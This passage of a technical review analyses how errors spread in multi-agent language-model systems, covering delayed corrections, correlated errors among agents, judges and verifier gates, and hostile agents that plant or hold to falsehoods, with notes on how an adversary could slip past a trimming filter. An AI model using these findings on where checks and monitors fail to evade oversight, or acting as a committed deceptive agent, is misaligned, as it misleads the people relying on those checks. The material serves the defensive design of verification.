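Fact-checking scores were close to their maximum by about 2 billion parameters. If cost is proportional to size, eight 1.7-billion-parameter models cost about as much as one 14-billion-parameter model, and each checks almost as well. Google's Gemma 4 family showed the same pattern. When the false answers were subtler, scores seemed to level off at a larger model size, and on school mathematics they kept improving up to about 4 billion parameters. Both results still favoured spreading the budget across several smaller models.

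In code tracing, the smallest models did no better than chance, so buying many of them would be useless. Itkin concludes that this task favours concentrating the budget on stronger models, up to the size where scores level off. The results are a reason to avoid models below about 4 billion parameters, but hardly a reason to buy a single large one. Above the 0.50 expected from guessing, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gained 0.015, 0.013 and 0.016 per billion parameters. These gains are about equal, far short of the steep rise the theorem requires. On more demanding programs, every model scored between 0.49 and 0.57, so none would have been a useful corrector.

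In these tests, the model received the right evidence and had only two answers to choose from. A real corrector often has to find the evidence and notice the error, and larger models may have a bigger advantage at those tasks. Itkin also assumes that a model's test score can stand in for its strength w in the network. The case for many small correctors is weaker if they all make the same mistakes (see "Errors that agents and checkers share").

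### When a corrector is wrong

The best strength for a fallible corrector depends on how accurate it is. For a single agent with an existing pull a towards the truth, the mean-square error is

(σ² + w² × b²) / (a + w)²,

where σ is the typical size of the push on the agent, b is the typical error of the corrector, and the two are unrelated. The first term in the numerator is the original fault, and the second is the error the corrector adds. The error is smallest when w = σ² / (a × b²).

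With σ and a both at 1, the formula gives:

| Corrector's strength | Typical corrector error 0.5 | Typical corrector error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no corrector) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| Extremely large | 0.25 | 4.00 |

Making an accurate corrector too strong does little harm, but an inaccurate one helps slightly when it is weak and more than doubles the error at strength 4. An operator who doesn't know how accurate a corrector is should therefore have agents treat its messages as one source among several.

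### Corrections that arrive late

In Itkin's *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents exchange views and also receive corrections based on an old version of their answers. The network's errors can be split into independent patterns, called modes, each of which follows the equation

e(t+1) = a × e(t) − β × e(t−δ).

Here a is the share of the error left after a round of exchange between agents, and δ is the delay in rounds. The dose β is the share of the old error that the correction subtracts each round. In a slow mode, a is close to 1, so the agents barely reduce the error by themselves.

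Suppose an estimate in a slow mode starts 10 points too high, the delay is two rounds and the dose is 0.8. The first correction reduces the error to 2 points. But the next two corrections still respond to the original 10-point error, so each subtracts another 8 points, which leaves the estimate 14 points too low. A few rounds later it is more than 21 points too high, and the swings keep growing. With a dose of 0.3, the estimate falls to 2.6 points too low and then settles near the truth.

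For a slow mode, the errors die out only if the dose stays below 2 × sin(π / (4δ + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | Dose must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

The limit rises if the agents also reduce errors themselves. At a delay of two, it rises from 0.618 to 0.78 when they remove half of the error each round. Correctors that hold their agents exactly at the truth never lower the limit if agents adjust to their neighbours in small enough steps.

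These limits apply to corrections that tell an agent how far to move, based on its old answer. "Lower your estimate by 8 points" is harmful if the agent has already lowered it. A correction that states the right value, such as "The official total is 240,000", is still correct three rounds later, and repeating it shouldn't make an agent overshoot. Reviewers who take several rounds to respond should therefore state the right value and say which version they checked.

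### How well the model fits real agents

The evidence that language-model agents behave this way is weak, as Itkin explains in some detail. In a simulation without language models, errors began to oscillate close to the predicted limit. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show that real agents follow it.

A second experiment used six language models and eight questions with numerical answers. Software calculated each correction from the true answer, and the prompt told the agents to follow the correction and use no outside knowledge. The dose was 0.5, which is stable when corrections are immediate but above the limit at a delay of five. With immediate corrections, at most 4% of runs for any model swung clearly to both sides of the truth. With the delay, 96 to 100% did so for five of the models, and 58% for the sixth. Itkin interprets this to mean that agents can pass on a delayed correction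 that outside software supplies. Because the experiment imposed the correction rule, it can't show that ordinary fact checking follows it. Itkin also found that the original software had recorded the delays wrongly, and withdrew or corrected several earlier claims.

A third experiment, which Itkin ran in September 2026, came closer to normal use. Groups of three agents answered 400 new factual questions while four fixed participants kept giving wrong answers. Another copy of the same model verified the agents' answers either immediately or after five rounds. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the second half of the runs.

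| Questions | Immediate verification | Delay of five rounds | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 11.8% | 11.1% | −0.7 (−2.4 to 0.8) |
| TruthfulQA | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.1 (−0.7 to 0.8) |

The delay had no clear effect on how often agents were wrong. Itkin mainly wanted to know whether the delay made their answers fluctuate more, but the data couldn't settle this. Agents declined to answer so often that the conclusion depended on how those cases were counted. Also, a language model that had already seen the overall results judged many of the answers, and nobody independently checked its judgements.

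Itkin hasn't tested the greedy rule for minimising H with language-model agents either. The model reduces each agent's view to one number and leaves out the reasons and sources behind a claim, which may determine whether another agent accepts it. It also assumes that agents average their neighbours' views, which real agents often don't do (see "How network structure changes the damage"). An operator could use the greedy rule to shortlist two or three placements, then plant errors to compare them.

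## Errors that agents and checkers share

Using several small correctors instead of one large one works only if they don't all make the same mistakes. The same is true of votes, panels of judges and gates placed one after another. If ten copies of the analyst in the heat pump system read researcher A's notes, all ten will calculate growth of 110%, so the other nine add nothing to the first.

### How many opinions ten agents are worth

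Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average combines N variances and N × (N − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = [N × σ² + N × (N − 1) × ρ × σ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] / N.

If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/N. The correlated group is therefore worth only as many independent agents as

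effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The formula comes from survey research, where neighbours often give similar answers.

In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin had Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, answer each of 30 factual questions ten times. The variance in the number of correct answers per question was 4.7 times what it would have been with independent errors. Setting 1 + 9ρ equal to 4.7 gives a ρ of 0.41. The table shows what this means for agents whose single estimates are typically off by 10.

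| Agents | Effective number | Typical error of the average | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

The ten runs never communicated. They erred together because some questions were harder for the model than others. All ten gave the same answer on 23 of the 30 questions. With only 30 questions, 0.41 is a rough estimate.

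Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a much higher correlation. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions whose answers people can only estimate, and measured each error in powers of ten. For the median model, 90.6% of the variation in error came from error shared by all of the model's answers to the same question. At that correlation, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single agent. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

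Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the error they shared unchanged, so the agents' growing agreement wasn't evidence of greater accuracy. Agents that revised their answers alone improved about as much as those that saw their teammates' answers. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and little room to reason, so larger reasoning models may do better.

### A vote among three models

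Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models decide the outcomes of 1,189 prediction market questions. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and one from OpenAI, which the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each was right on 81 to 82% of the questions. If three models are independent and each is right 82% of the time, at least two of them are right in

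0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 91%

of cases. The actual majority was right on 82.9%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 83.4%, one percentage point above the best single model. That is about 12 questions, which could be chance.

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Kota's figures also imply that all three were wrong on about 114 questions, compared with about 7 expected if their errors were independent.

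All three models read the same packet of up to ten search results for each question. One question was whether an actor would host a television show. None of the results mentioned him, so all three models wrongly answered no. Voting can't correct an error caused by evidence that every model lacks, just as it can't correct one caused by a false input given to all agents (see "Finding the agent where an error begins"). On another question, the packet contained the evidence, but all three models read it too cautiously. Kota gives examples of both kinds of failure but doesn't count how often each occurred.

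In a second arrangement, the models read one another's reasoning before they voted, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones, but a difference in the prompts seems a more likely cause. The exchange changed 45 answers for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't account for a gap of about 80 questions. Even before the exchange, unanimous answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the plain vote.

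The votes are still useful for deciding which answers people should review. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Sending those 211 questions to people would have exposed 89 of the majority's 203 errors. Also sending the unanimous answers with below-median confidence would have raised the total to 191, but people would have had to review 53% of all questions.

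### Checks in series

Designers often place gates in a row, so that an answer goes forward only if every gate accepts it. Suppose half of all answers start out wrong, each gate lets through 30% of the wrong ones, and no gate rejects a right one. If the gates err independently, five of them let through 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the wrong answers, and 99.8% of the answers that pass are right.

But some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle, and a gate misses 5% of the obvious ones and 55% of the subtle ones. The average miss rate is still 30%. Two such gates let through 0.25% of the obvious errors (0.05²) and 30% of the subtle ones (0.55²), which is 15% overall, compared with 9% if every error were equally hard to catch. The first gate removes nearly all the obvious errors, so most of the errors that reach the second gate are subtle.

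Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general model. Each error has its own miss rate α, and k gates let through the average of α^k over all errors. For two gates, that average is the square of the mean miss rate plus the variance of α. The correlation between two gates is

ρ = variance of α / (mean of α × (1 − mean of α)).

In the example, the variance is 0.0625 and ρ is 0.0625/0.21, or 0.30. If a share p of answers starts out right, the share right among those that pass every gate is

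p / (p + (1 − p) × average of α^k).

Han's own example also has a mean miss rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, but α varies continuously between 0 and 1, so gates nearly always miss some errors. The table tracks 1,000 answers, 500 of which start out wrong.

| Gates | Wrong answers left if gates are independent | In Han's model | Share right if gates are independent | In Han's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
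| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 98.2% |

The first gate misses 30% of the errors that reach it, and the fifth misses 74%. If all errors were either obvious or subtle, the share correct after five gates would be 97.5% with the same correlation between gates. The correlation between two gates therefore doesn't determine how well a long row of gates performs, which depends on how many errors almost every gate misses.

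Some errors may get past every gate, for example because all the gates use the same wrong table. If these make up 10% of the errors, 50 of the 500 wrong answers always pass. The share of passed answers that are right then can't exceed 500/550, or 91%, however many gates the operator adds.

Correlation also changes how many gates an operator should use. Suppose a gate costs 1 per answer and a wrong answer that gets through costs 100. If the gates are independent, the third saves 3.15 per answer and the fourth saves 0.95, so the operator should use three. In Han's model, the fourth saves 1.46 and the fifth saves 0.85, so the operator should use four. The extra gate is worthwhile because correlated gates leave more errors behind, even though it catches a smaller share of them. The operator needs 15 correlated gates for 99% of passed answers to be right, compared with 4 independent ones. Each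 gate still saves less than the one before, as with correctors (see "Choosing which agents to tie to the truth"), and when only invisible errors remain, another gate of the same kind saves nothing.

Real gates also reject some right answers, so a long row of gates can do harm. In another of Han's examples, gates accept 67% of right answers on average. The share of passing answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five gates and falls to 62% after twenty. By then, gates almost always accept the errors that remain, while each new gate still rejects some right answers.

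Han tested the model only on simulated data. Operators can estimate the correlation for their own checker by running it twice on errors their system has made. If the checker passes 30% of the errors in each run, and 15% of the errors pass both runs, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.29. Finding the invisible errors takes many more runs. In Han's simulation, fifty runs per error were enough to distinguish errors the checker always missed from errors it missed 97% of the time, but five were not.

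The errors used to test a checker should come from the operator's own system, because a checker that is good at catching other models' mistakes may still be poor at catching its own. Han cites an experiment in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

### How widely models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

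Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by subtracting the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

A better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors come from questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Models could therefore share more errors without coming to reason alike. For an operator, the cause matters only if the answer key is wrong. Otherwise, upgrading every agent to a better model reduces the number of errors but may leave errors that are more alike.

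Shared errors also bias checkers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

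Newer studies find similar patterns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine models, making the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, so adding the weaker models lowered accuracy. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

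No method that chooses among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that the share of open-ended questions all of them missed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what correlations between pairs of models implied. When a set of hard science questions came with answer options, at least one model was almost always right, perhaps sometimes by luck. Without the options, all the models missed some of the same questions.

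### Measured correlations and voting rules

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measures how much of this correlation remains when the models come from different developers. The study collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. It reports latent correlations, which are correlations between the continuous scores assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no votes. These are usually higher than the correlations between the votes themselves, so they shouldn't be used directly in the effective-number formula.

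When the same model voted repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes barely helped. Between open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, if agents are each right 80% of the time and their correlation is 0.6, the majority will be wrong in about 14% of cases, however many agents vote. A single agent would be wrong in 20% of cases, and a large group with independent errors would be wrong in almost none.

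Correlation also affects how many approvals an operator should require. If five checkers each approve 25% of bad items, all five would approve only 0.1% of bad items when their errors are independent, but 25% when the checkers are identical. Requiring a unanimous vote therefore offers less protection than it appears to when checkers' errors are correlated.

Li and Hai used half of the items to choose voting thresholds and the other half to test them. On their scale, the average loss was 60.3 with a simple majority. Setting thresholds by the relative harm of false approvals and false rejections, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.5. Also accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.8. Most of the improvement came from weighing the harm of the two errors, which an operator can do without measuring correlations.

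### Why a weaker checker can be worth more

The value of a second checker depends on how many of the first checker's misses it catches. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and the first checker catches 80. The operator can add a newer version of the first checker's model, which catches 85 of the 100 on its own, or a different checker that catches only 60.

| Second checker | Caught alone | Caught among the first checker's 20 misses | Errors left |
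|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version of the same model | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| Weaker checker with independent errors | 60 | 12 | 8 |

The newer version catches the same 80 errors as the first checker and 5 more. The weaker checker catches 60% of the errors the first one missed, or 12 of the 20. Even if its errors aren't fully independent of the first checker's, it is the better choice as long as it catches more than 5 of those 20. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which could cancel the advantage if the weaker checker rejects much more good work.

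Goel and colleagues found something similar when they trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model improved more on tasks where the two differed more. This evidence is indirect, because training on a model's labels is different from being checked by that model.

### Which differences help

**Using different model families** reduces error slightly. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of the five. But none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, changed the error by about 1% at most.

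Models from different developers do not reliably make different errors. Li and Hai found no clear link between model family and correlation on bad items after adjusting for capability and task. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that correlations were often higher within a family, but that they also varied between sets of questions and often rose when agents worked in a chain or debated. An operator should therefore measure how often two models fail together on the intended task and in the planned arrangement. Such measurements cover unplanned errors but not deliberate coordination (see "Hostile and committed agents").

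**Using other information** probably helps more, though the evidence is less direct. The contrast between the radiology and financial checks supports this (see "Where to check a pipeline"). Kota's three models shared one search, and giving each its own would have been an obvious next test. Separate searches may still return the same wrong page, so the sources need to differ too. For the heat pump report, a checker could compare the trade association's sales figures with registration data from a government agency.

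**Tools that compute** remove only errors of computation. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors of an estimate and let software multiply them. The error rose by about half an order of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had chosen the wrong factors, which exact multiplication couldn't fix. In the heat pump example, a calculator would also give the analyst's 110%.

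Software checkers can also repeat the same kinds of errors. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers. In each group, a small model answered one mathematics problem eight times, and software marked the answers. The correlation between marking errors within a group was 0.53, so eight marks provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered strongly when the answers contained fractions or roots, which can be written in several ways, although differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of the pattern. Asking the model for another answer in the same format is therefore unlikely to avoid the checker's error.

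**Comparing agents' reasons** can recover a correct answer that a vote would discard. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the step where agents' arguments diverge and has a model judge only the evidence at that point. In tests with small models, the method beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. It helps much less when every agent is wrong, and part of the gain came from training the judge to ignore how many agents supported each side.

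**People** have different training from the models and can consult other sources, so their errors probably overlap less with the models' errors. None of these studies measured that overlap. Kota, for instance, proposed sending uncertain questions to people but did not test how well people answer them.

### When people read the same summary

People who check a system's work by reading an AI summary of it lose some of their independence. Suppose three managers review the heat pump report, and each misses a serious error 20% of the time when working from the full sources. If they err independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³).

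Now suppose all three managers read the same summary, which omits the decisive figure in 10% of cases. All three then miss the error in that 10% and in 0.8% of the rest, for a total of 10.7%. The correlation between their misses is 0.29, so by the formula they still count as 1.9 reviewers, but that number doesn't show that none of them can see 10% of the errors. If one manager reads the sources instead, all three miss the error in only 2.7% of cases.

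Evidence about people in this situation is thin. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2011 experiment in which people's estimates converged under social influence without becoming more accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants for the same job with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. Even when every firm picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. Part of that difference is legitimate, because careful, independent recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But recruiters who simply followed these rankings would be much less independent than 20 separate firms appear to be.

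Giving each reviewer a summary from a different model might help a little, but the summaries could all leave out the same figure, particularly if the models work from the same draft. It would be safer for one reviewer to read the sources and record a judgement before seeing any summary. An operator can test how much reading the sources helps by removing a decisive figure from some summaries and comparing how often reviewers notice the omission with and without the sources.

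## Hostile and committed agents

The shared errors described so far arise by accident. An opponent can plant a false figure where nobody is checking, and an agent under the opponent's control can repeat it in every round, whatever its neighbours reply. In most of the earlier examples, each further check added less than the last, but against an opponent the first check can be almost worthless and the second extremely valuable.

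### Two routes to the same mistake

Suppose both researchers in the heat pump system look up sales, and someone has planted a web page with the false total of 420,000. Each researcher passes the figure on with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and the analyst uses it if either sends it. The error stays out of the report only if both researchers leave the figure out, so the risk is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. The table shows the risk after the operator adds perfect gates to the researchers' messages.

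| Researchers with a gate | Risk of a false report | Reduction from the last gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | |
| One | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0 | 0.90 |

The second gate reduces the risk ten times as much as the first. With three such routes, successive gates would reduce it by 0.009, 0.09 and 0.90. The pattern also holds for imperfect gates. If each gate catches 80% of false figures, the first lowers the risk from 0.99 to 0.92 and the second lowers it to 0.33.

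Two gates on the same route tend to catch the same errors, so the second adds less. Gates on separate routes depend on each other, because closing one route achieves little while the other is open.

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection (see "Choosing which agents to tie to the truth") doesn't apply here. Suppose a false report causes a loss of 1 and the operator can place two checks. One gate alone would save 0.09, while two unrelated checks would save 0.10 each, so the greedy method picks the unrelated checks. They save 0.20 in total, but the two gates together would have saved 0.99. An operator can avoid this mistake by treating all the gates needed to close every route as a single option.

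Another option is to check the analyst's output, where the routes meet. A gate there that catches 80% of errors would save 0.79, compared with 0.66 for two equally accurate gates on the researchers. Errors may be harder to recognise by then, but the single gate would still save at least as much as the two if it caught 67% of them.

An opponent who knows which route has a gate will use the other one. If the opponent gets one attempt, adding one gate leaves the risk at 0.90, and adding a second reduces it to 0. If an accidental error is equally likely to start with either researcher, the first gate halves the risk from 0.90 to 0.45, and the second reduces it to 0.

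### Correctors against a planted falsehood

Returns can also rise when agents discuss a question over several rounds. In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin analyses a network in which each agent believes either the truth or a planted falsehood. In each round, ordinary agents usually adopt the majority view among their neighbours and occasionally pick a view at random. Correctors always support the truth, and committed agents always support the falsehood.

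In a mesh, every agent sees nearly the same votes, so all the undecided agents move together to whichever side is ahead. Suppose 100 undecided agents start out evenly split on average, with 20 committed agents against the truth. The random split typically gives one side a lead of about 10 votes. A normal approximation then gives these chances that the truth wins:

| Correctors | Chance that the truth wins |
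|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 40 | 98% |

The first ten correctors add 14 percentage points and the next ten add 34. Returns diminish only after there are as many correctors as committed agents. The chance also changes more sharply in larger groups. With 10,000 undecided agents and 2,000 committed ones, it rises from 16% to 84% as the number of correctors grows from 1,900 to 2,100.

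In other networks, an agent with more links influences more neighbours, so Itkin compares the total number of links on each side. The truth should win if

total links of the correctors > total links of the committed agents.

Six committed agents with four links each have 24 links in total, so beating them takes seven correctors with four links each, but only two with 15 links each. Itkin's proof assumes all agents have about the same number of links, so the evidence that well-connected correctors have an advantage comes mainly from simulations, whose results were within about 5% of the prediction.

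Comparing the total numbers of correctors and committed agents fails when the network consists of separate communities. Itkin shows that each community then needs enough correctors of its own. Suppose an opponent places two committed agents in each of three equally sized teams that hardly communicate with each other, and every agent has the same number of links. Seven correctors in one team outnumber the six committed agents overall but win only that team. Six correctors split evenly between two teams win both, and nine split evenly among the three teams win all of them.

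Removing a falsehood also takes more correctors than preventing one. Itkin calculated this for large, sparse networks in which every agent has five neighbours. If 10% of agents are committed to the falsehood and the others start evenly split, slightly more than 10% of agents need to be correctors. If the others already believe the falsehood, the share rises to about 32%. In that case, an agent changes its view only when at least three of its five neighbours support the truth, so a lone corrector persuades nobody. Even if almost no committed agents remain, about 28% of agents must be correctors. Removing the hostile agents therefore doesn't undo the damage once the others believe the falsehood and repeat it to one another.

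### Tests with 25 agents

Itkin tested the effect of correctors' position in a network of 25 copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, where a few agents had many links. Six committed agents supported the wrong option. The options had no content, so the other agents could do little except copy. The correct option had an even chance of winning with about 1.7 correctors when they were placed at the agents with the most links, and with about 7 when they were placed at random. This fourfold difference is close to the prediction, but it applies to an even chance of winning, not reliable success, and each point on the curves comes from only 40 runs.

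Those correctors simply repeated the right answer. In a harder test, each corrector was a Qwen3-4B model that read evidence, reasoned about a factual question and was right 89% of the time on average. It then took 3.8 correctors placed at the best-connected agents to give the truth an even chance, compared with 10 placed at random, the upper end of the range tested. Even the well-placed correctors didn't raise the truth's chances far above even.

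With four correctors and six committed agents, placing the correctors at well-connected agents rather than random ones raised the truth's chance of winning by 0.75 when the vote had no content. It made no difference when every agent had full evidence. This comparison used only 12 questions, but it fits the evidence that topology matters less when agents can answer without their neighbours. An operator who can give every agent the relevant document may gain more from doing so than from choosing where to put a corrector.

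The majority model also assumes that agents copy their neighbours. Dhayalkar's committed agents mostly divided the group instead of winning it over (see "How network structure changes the damage").

### A fallible corrector at the hub

It is dangerous to put a corrector that makes mistakes in the best-connected position. In Itkin's model, a corrector that is right with probability q counts for its number of links multiplied by 2q − 1. A corrector that is right 90% of the time counts for 80% of its links, and one that is right half the time counts for none of them. In a test with six correctors and six committed agents, the chance that the truth would win rose steadily with 2q − 1 and passed one half when correctors were right about 70% of the time.

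That average doesn't show how the group fails. Suppose one corrector has 20 links and is right 80% of the time, while the committed agents have 3 links in total. The corrector's links always outweigh theirs, so the whole group is wrong whenever the corrector is, which is 20% of the time. If there were instead five correctors with 4 links each, the same accuracy and independent errors, the group would be right 94% of the time, because the truth wins whenever at least three of them are right.

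Itkin therefore adds the condition that no single corrector may have more influence than the margin the others provide. If the committed agents had 10 links instead of 3, four of the five small correctors would have to be right. The group would then be right only 74% of the time, which is worse than with the single hub. Splitting a corrector helps only if the group can still be right when one of the parts fails. It doesn't help if the five always make the same mistakes (see "Errors that agents and checkers share").

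### One agent that never gives way

A single committed agent may be enough to move a group whose other members are willing to compromise. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In a mesh of N agents where one is certain of a falsehood and the others start out certain that it is false, the others' final credence in the falsehood is

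(1 − γ) / (1 + γ × (N − 2)),

where γ is the weight each agent keeps on its first answer. The formula assumes that agents weigh all their neighbours equally and give no extra weight to their own latest answer.

| Weight on own first answer | Final credence with 5 agents | With 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |

Abedini and colleagues draw three defences from the model: adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn, and reducing their trust in a suspected adversary. A larger group costs more to run, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree. The first two defences also make it harder for a correct agent to persuade the others. If the one agent that never gives way is right, the same formula gives the others' final credence in the truth. In a group of five, agents that keep a weight of 0.5 on a wrong first answer would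 reach a credence of only 20%.

Reducing trust can avoid this problem if the system can tell the two kinds of agent apart. In the group of five with γ at 0.1, cutting the weight on the committed agent from 25% to 5% lowers the final credence in the falsehood from 69% to 31%. Abedini and colleagues built a defence that adjusts these weights during the discussion, and report that it stayed effective against attackers who adapted to it. They also report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matched groups from several model families. This conflicts with Dhayalkar's finding that models often move to views outside the range between their own and a neighbour's, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of each effect.

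### Filters that discard extreme values

Computer scientists have long studied how honest agents can agree when others lie, a problem called resilient consensus. In a mesh, a method that guarantees agreement exists only if

N ≥ 3B + 1,

where N is the number of agents and B is the number that may behave dishonestly. Four agents can therefore tolerate one dishonest agent, and ten can tolerate three. Three agents can't tolerate even one. Suppose the first agent hears "240,000" from the second, while the third claims that the second said "420,000". The first agent can't tell which of the other two is lying.

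Other networks must also be well connected. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), if connectivity is 2B or less, some set of B coordinated agents can prevent the others from agreeing on certain results, whatever method they use. A star has a connectivity of 1, so it can't tolerate even one dishonest agent if that agent is the hub.

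One common defence is a filter that sorts the values an agent receives and discards the B largest and the B smallest. If the values are 235,000, 240,000, 240,000, 242,000 and 420,000, and B is 1, the filter leaves the middle three. The filter may discard honest values, but if at most B agents are dishonest, it removes every dishonest value outside the honest range. A value above that range could remain only if the B values discarded from the top were also dishonest, which would require B + 1 dishonest agents.

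When each agent filters only its own neighbours' messages, high connectivity does not guarantee agreement. Suppose two groups of ten agents each form a mesh, and every agent also reads one partner in the other group. Splitting this network would require removing ten agents. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each agent's filter discards its partner's value as extreme, and the groups never agree, even if every agent is honest. The 2012 paper uses a stronger property, called robustness, that rules out such divisions. In a robust network, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with so many neighbours outside its own group that the filter cannot discard all their values.

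Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether language models reach agreement when it is possible under this theory. In a mesh, 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while dishonest copies tried to prevent agreement. With 15 honest copies, the condition holds for up to seven dishonest ones. The table shows how often all the honest copies ended with the same number, in ten runs per setting.

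| Temperature | Two dishonest agents, prompts only | With filter | Four dishonest agents, prompts only | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Even well inside the safe range, the honest agents often failed to agree, but the filter almost always restored agreement. More rounds didn't help. With six dishonest agents and no filter, no run ended in agreement after 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that a suitable method exists, and telling a model to move towards the bulk of the proposals evidently isn't one.

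Even in runs with no dishonest agents, agreement rose from 60% to 100% when the filter discarded six values from each end. Discarding 12 of at most 15 values leaves each agent with no more than three central ones, so the agents can easily choose the same number. An operator who knows only an upper limit on the number of dishonest agents can therefore still use the filter, at least for this task.

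The filter also worked beyond the theoretical limit, but the test wasn't hard, because the dishonest agents pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas warn that an adversary whose proposals stay among the honest values could evade the filter. In a second, densely linked network, the agents usually agreed without a filter when the theoretical condition held, so the filter added little.

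### Agreement on the wrong answer

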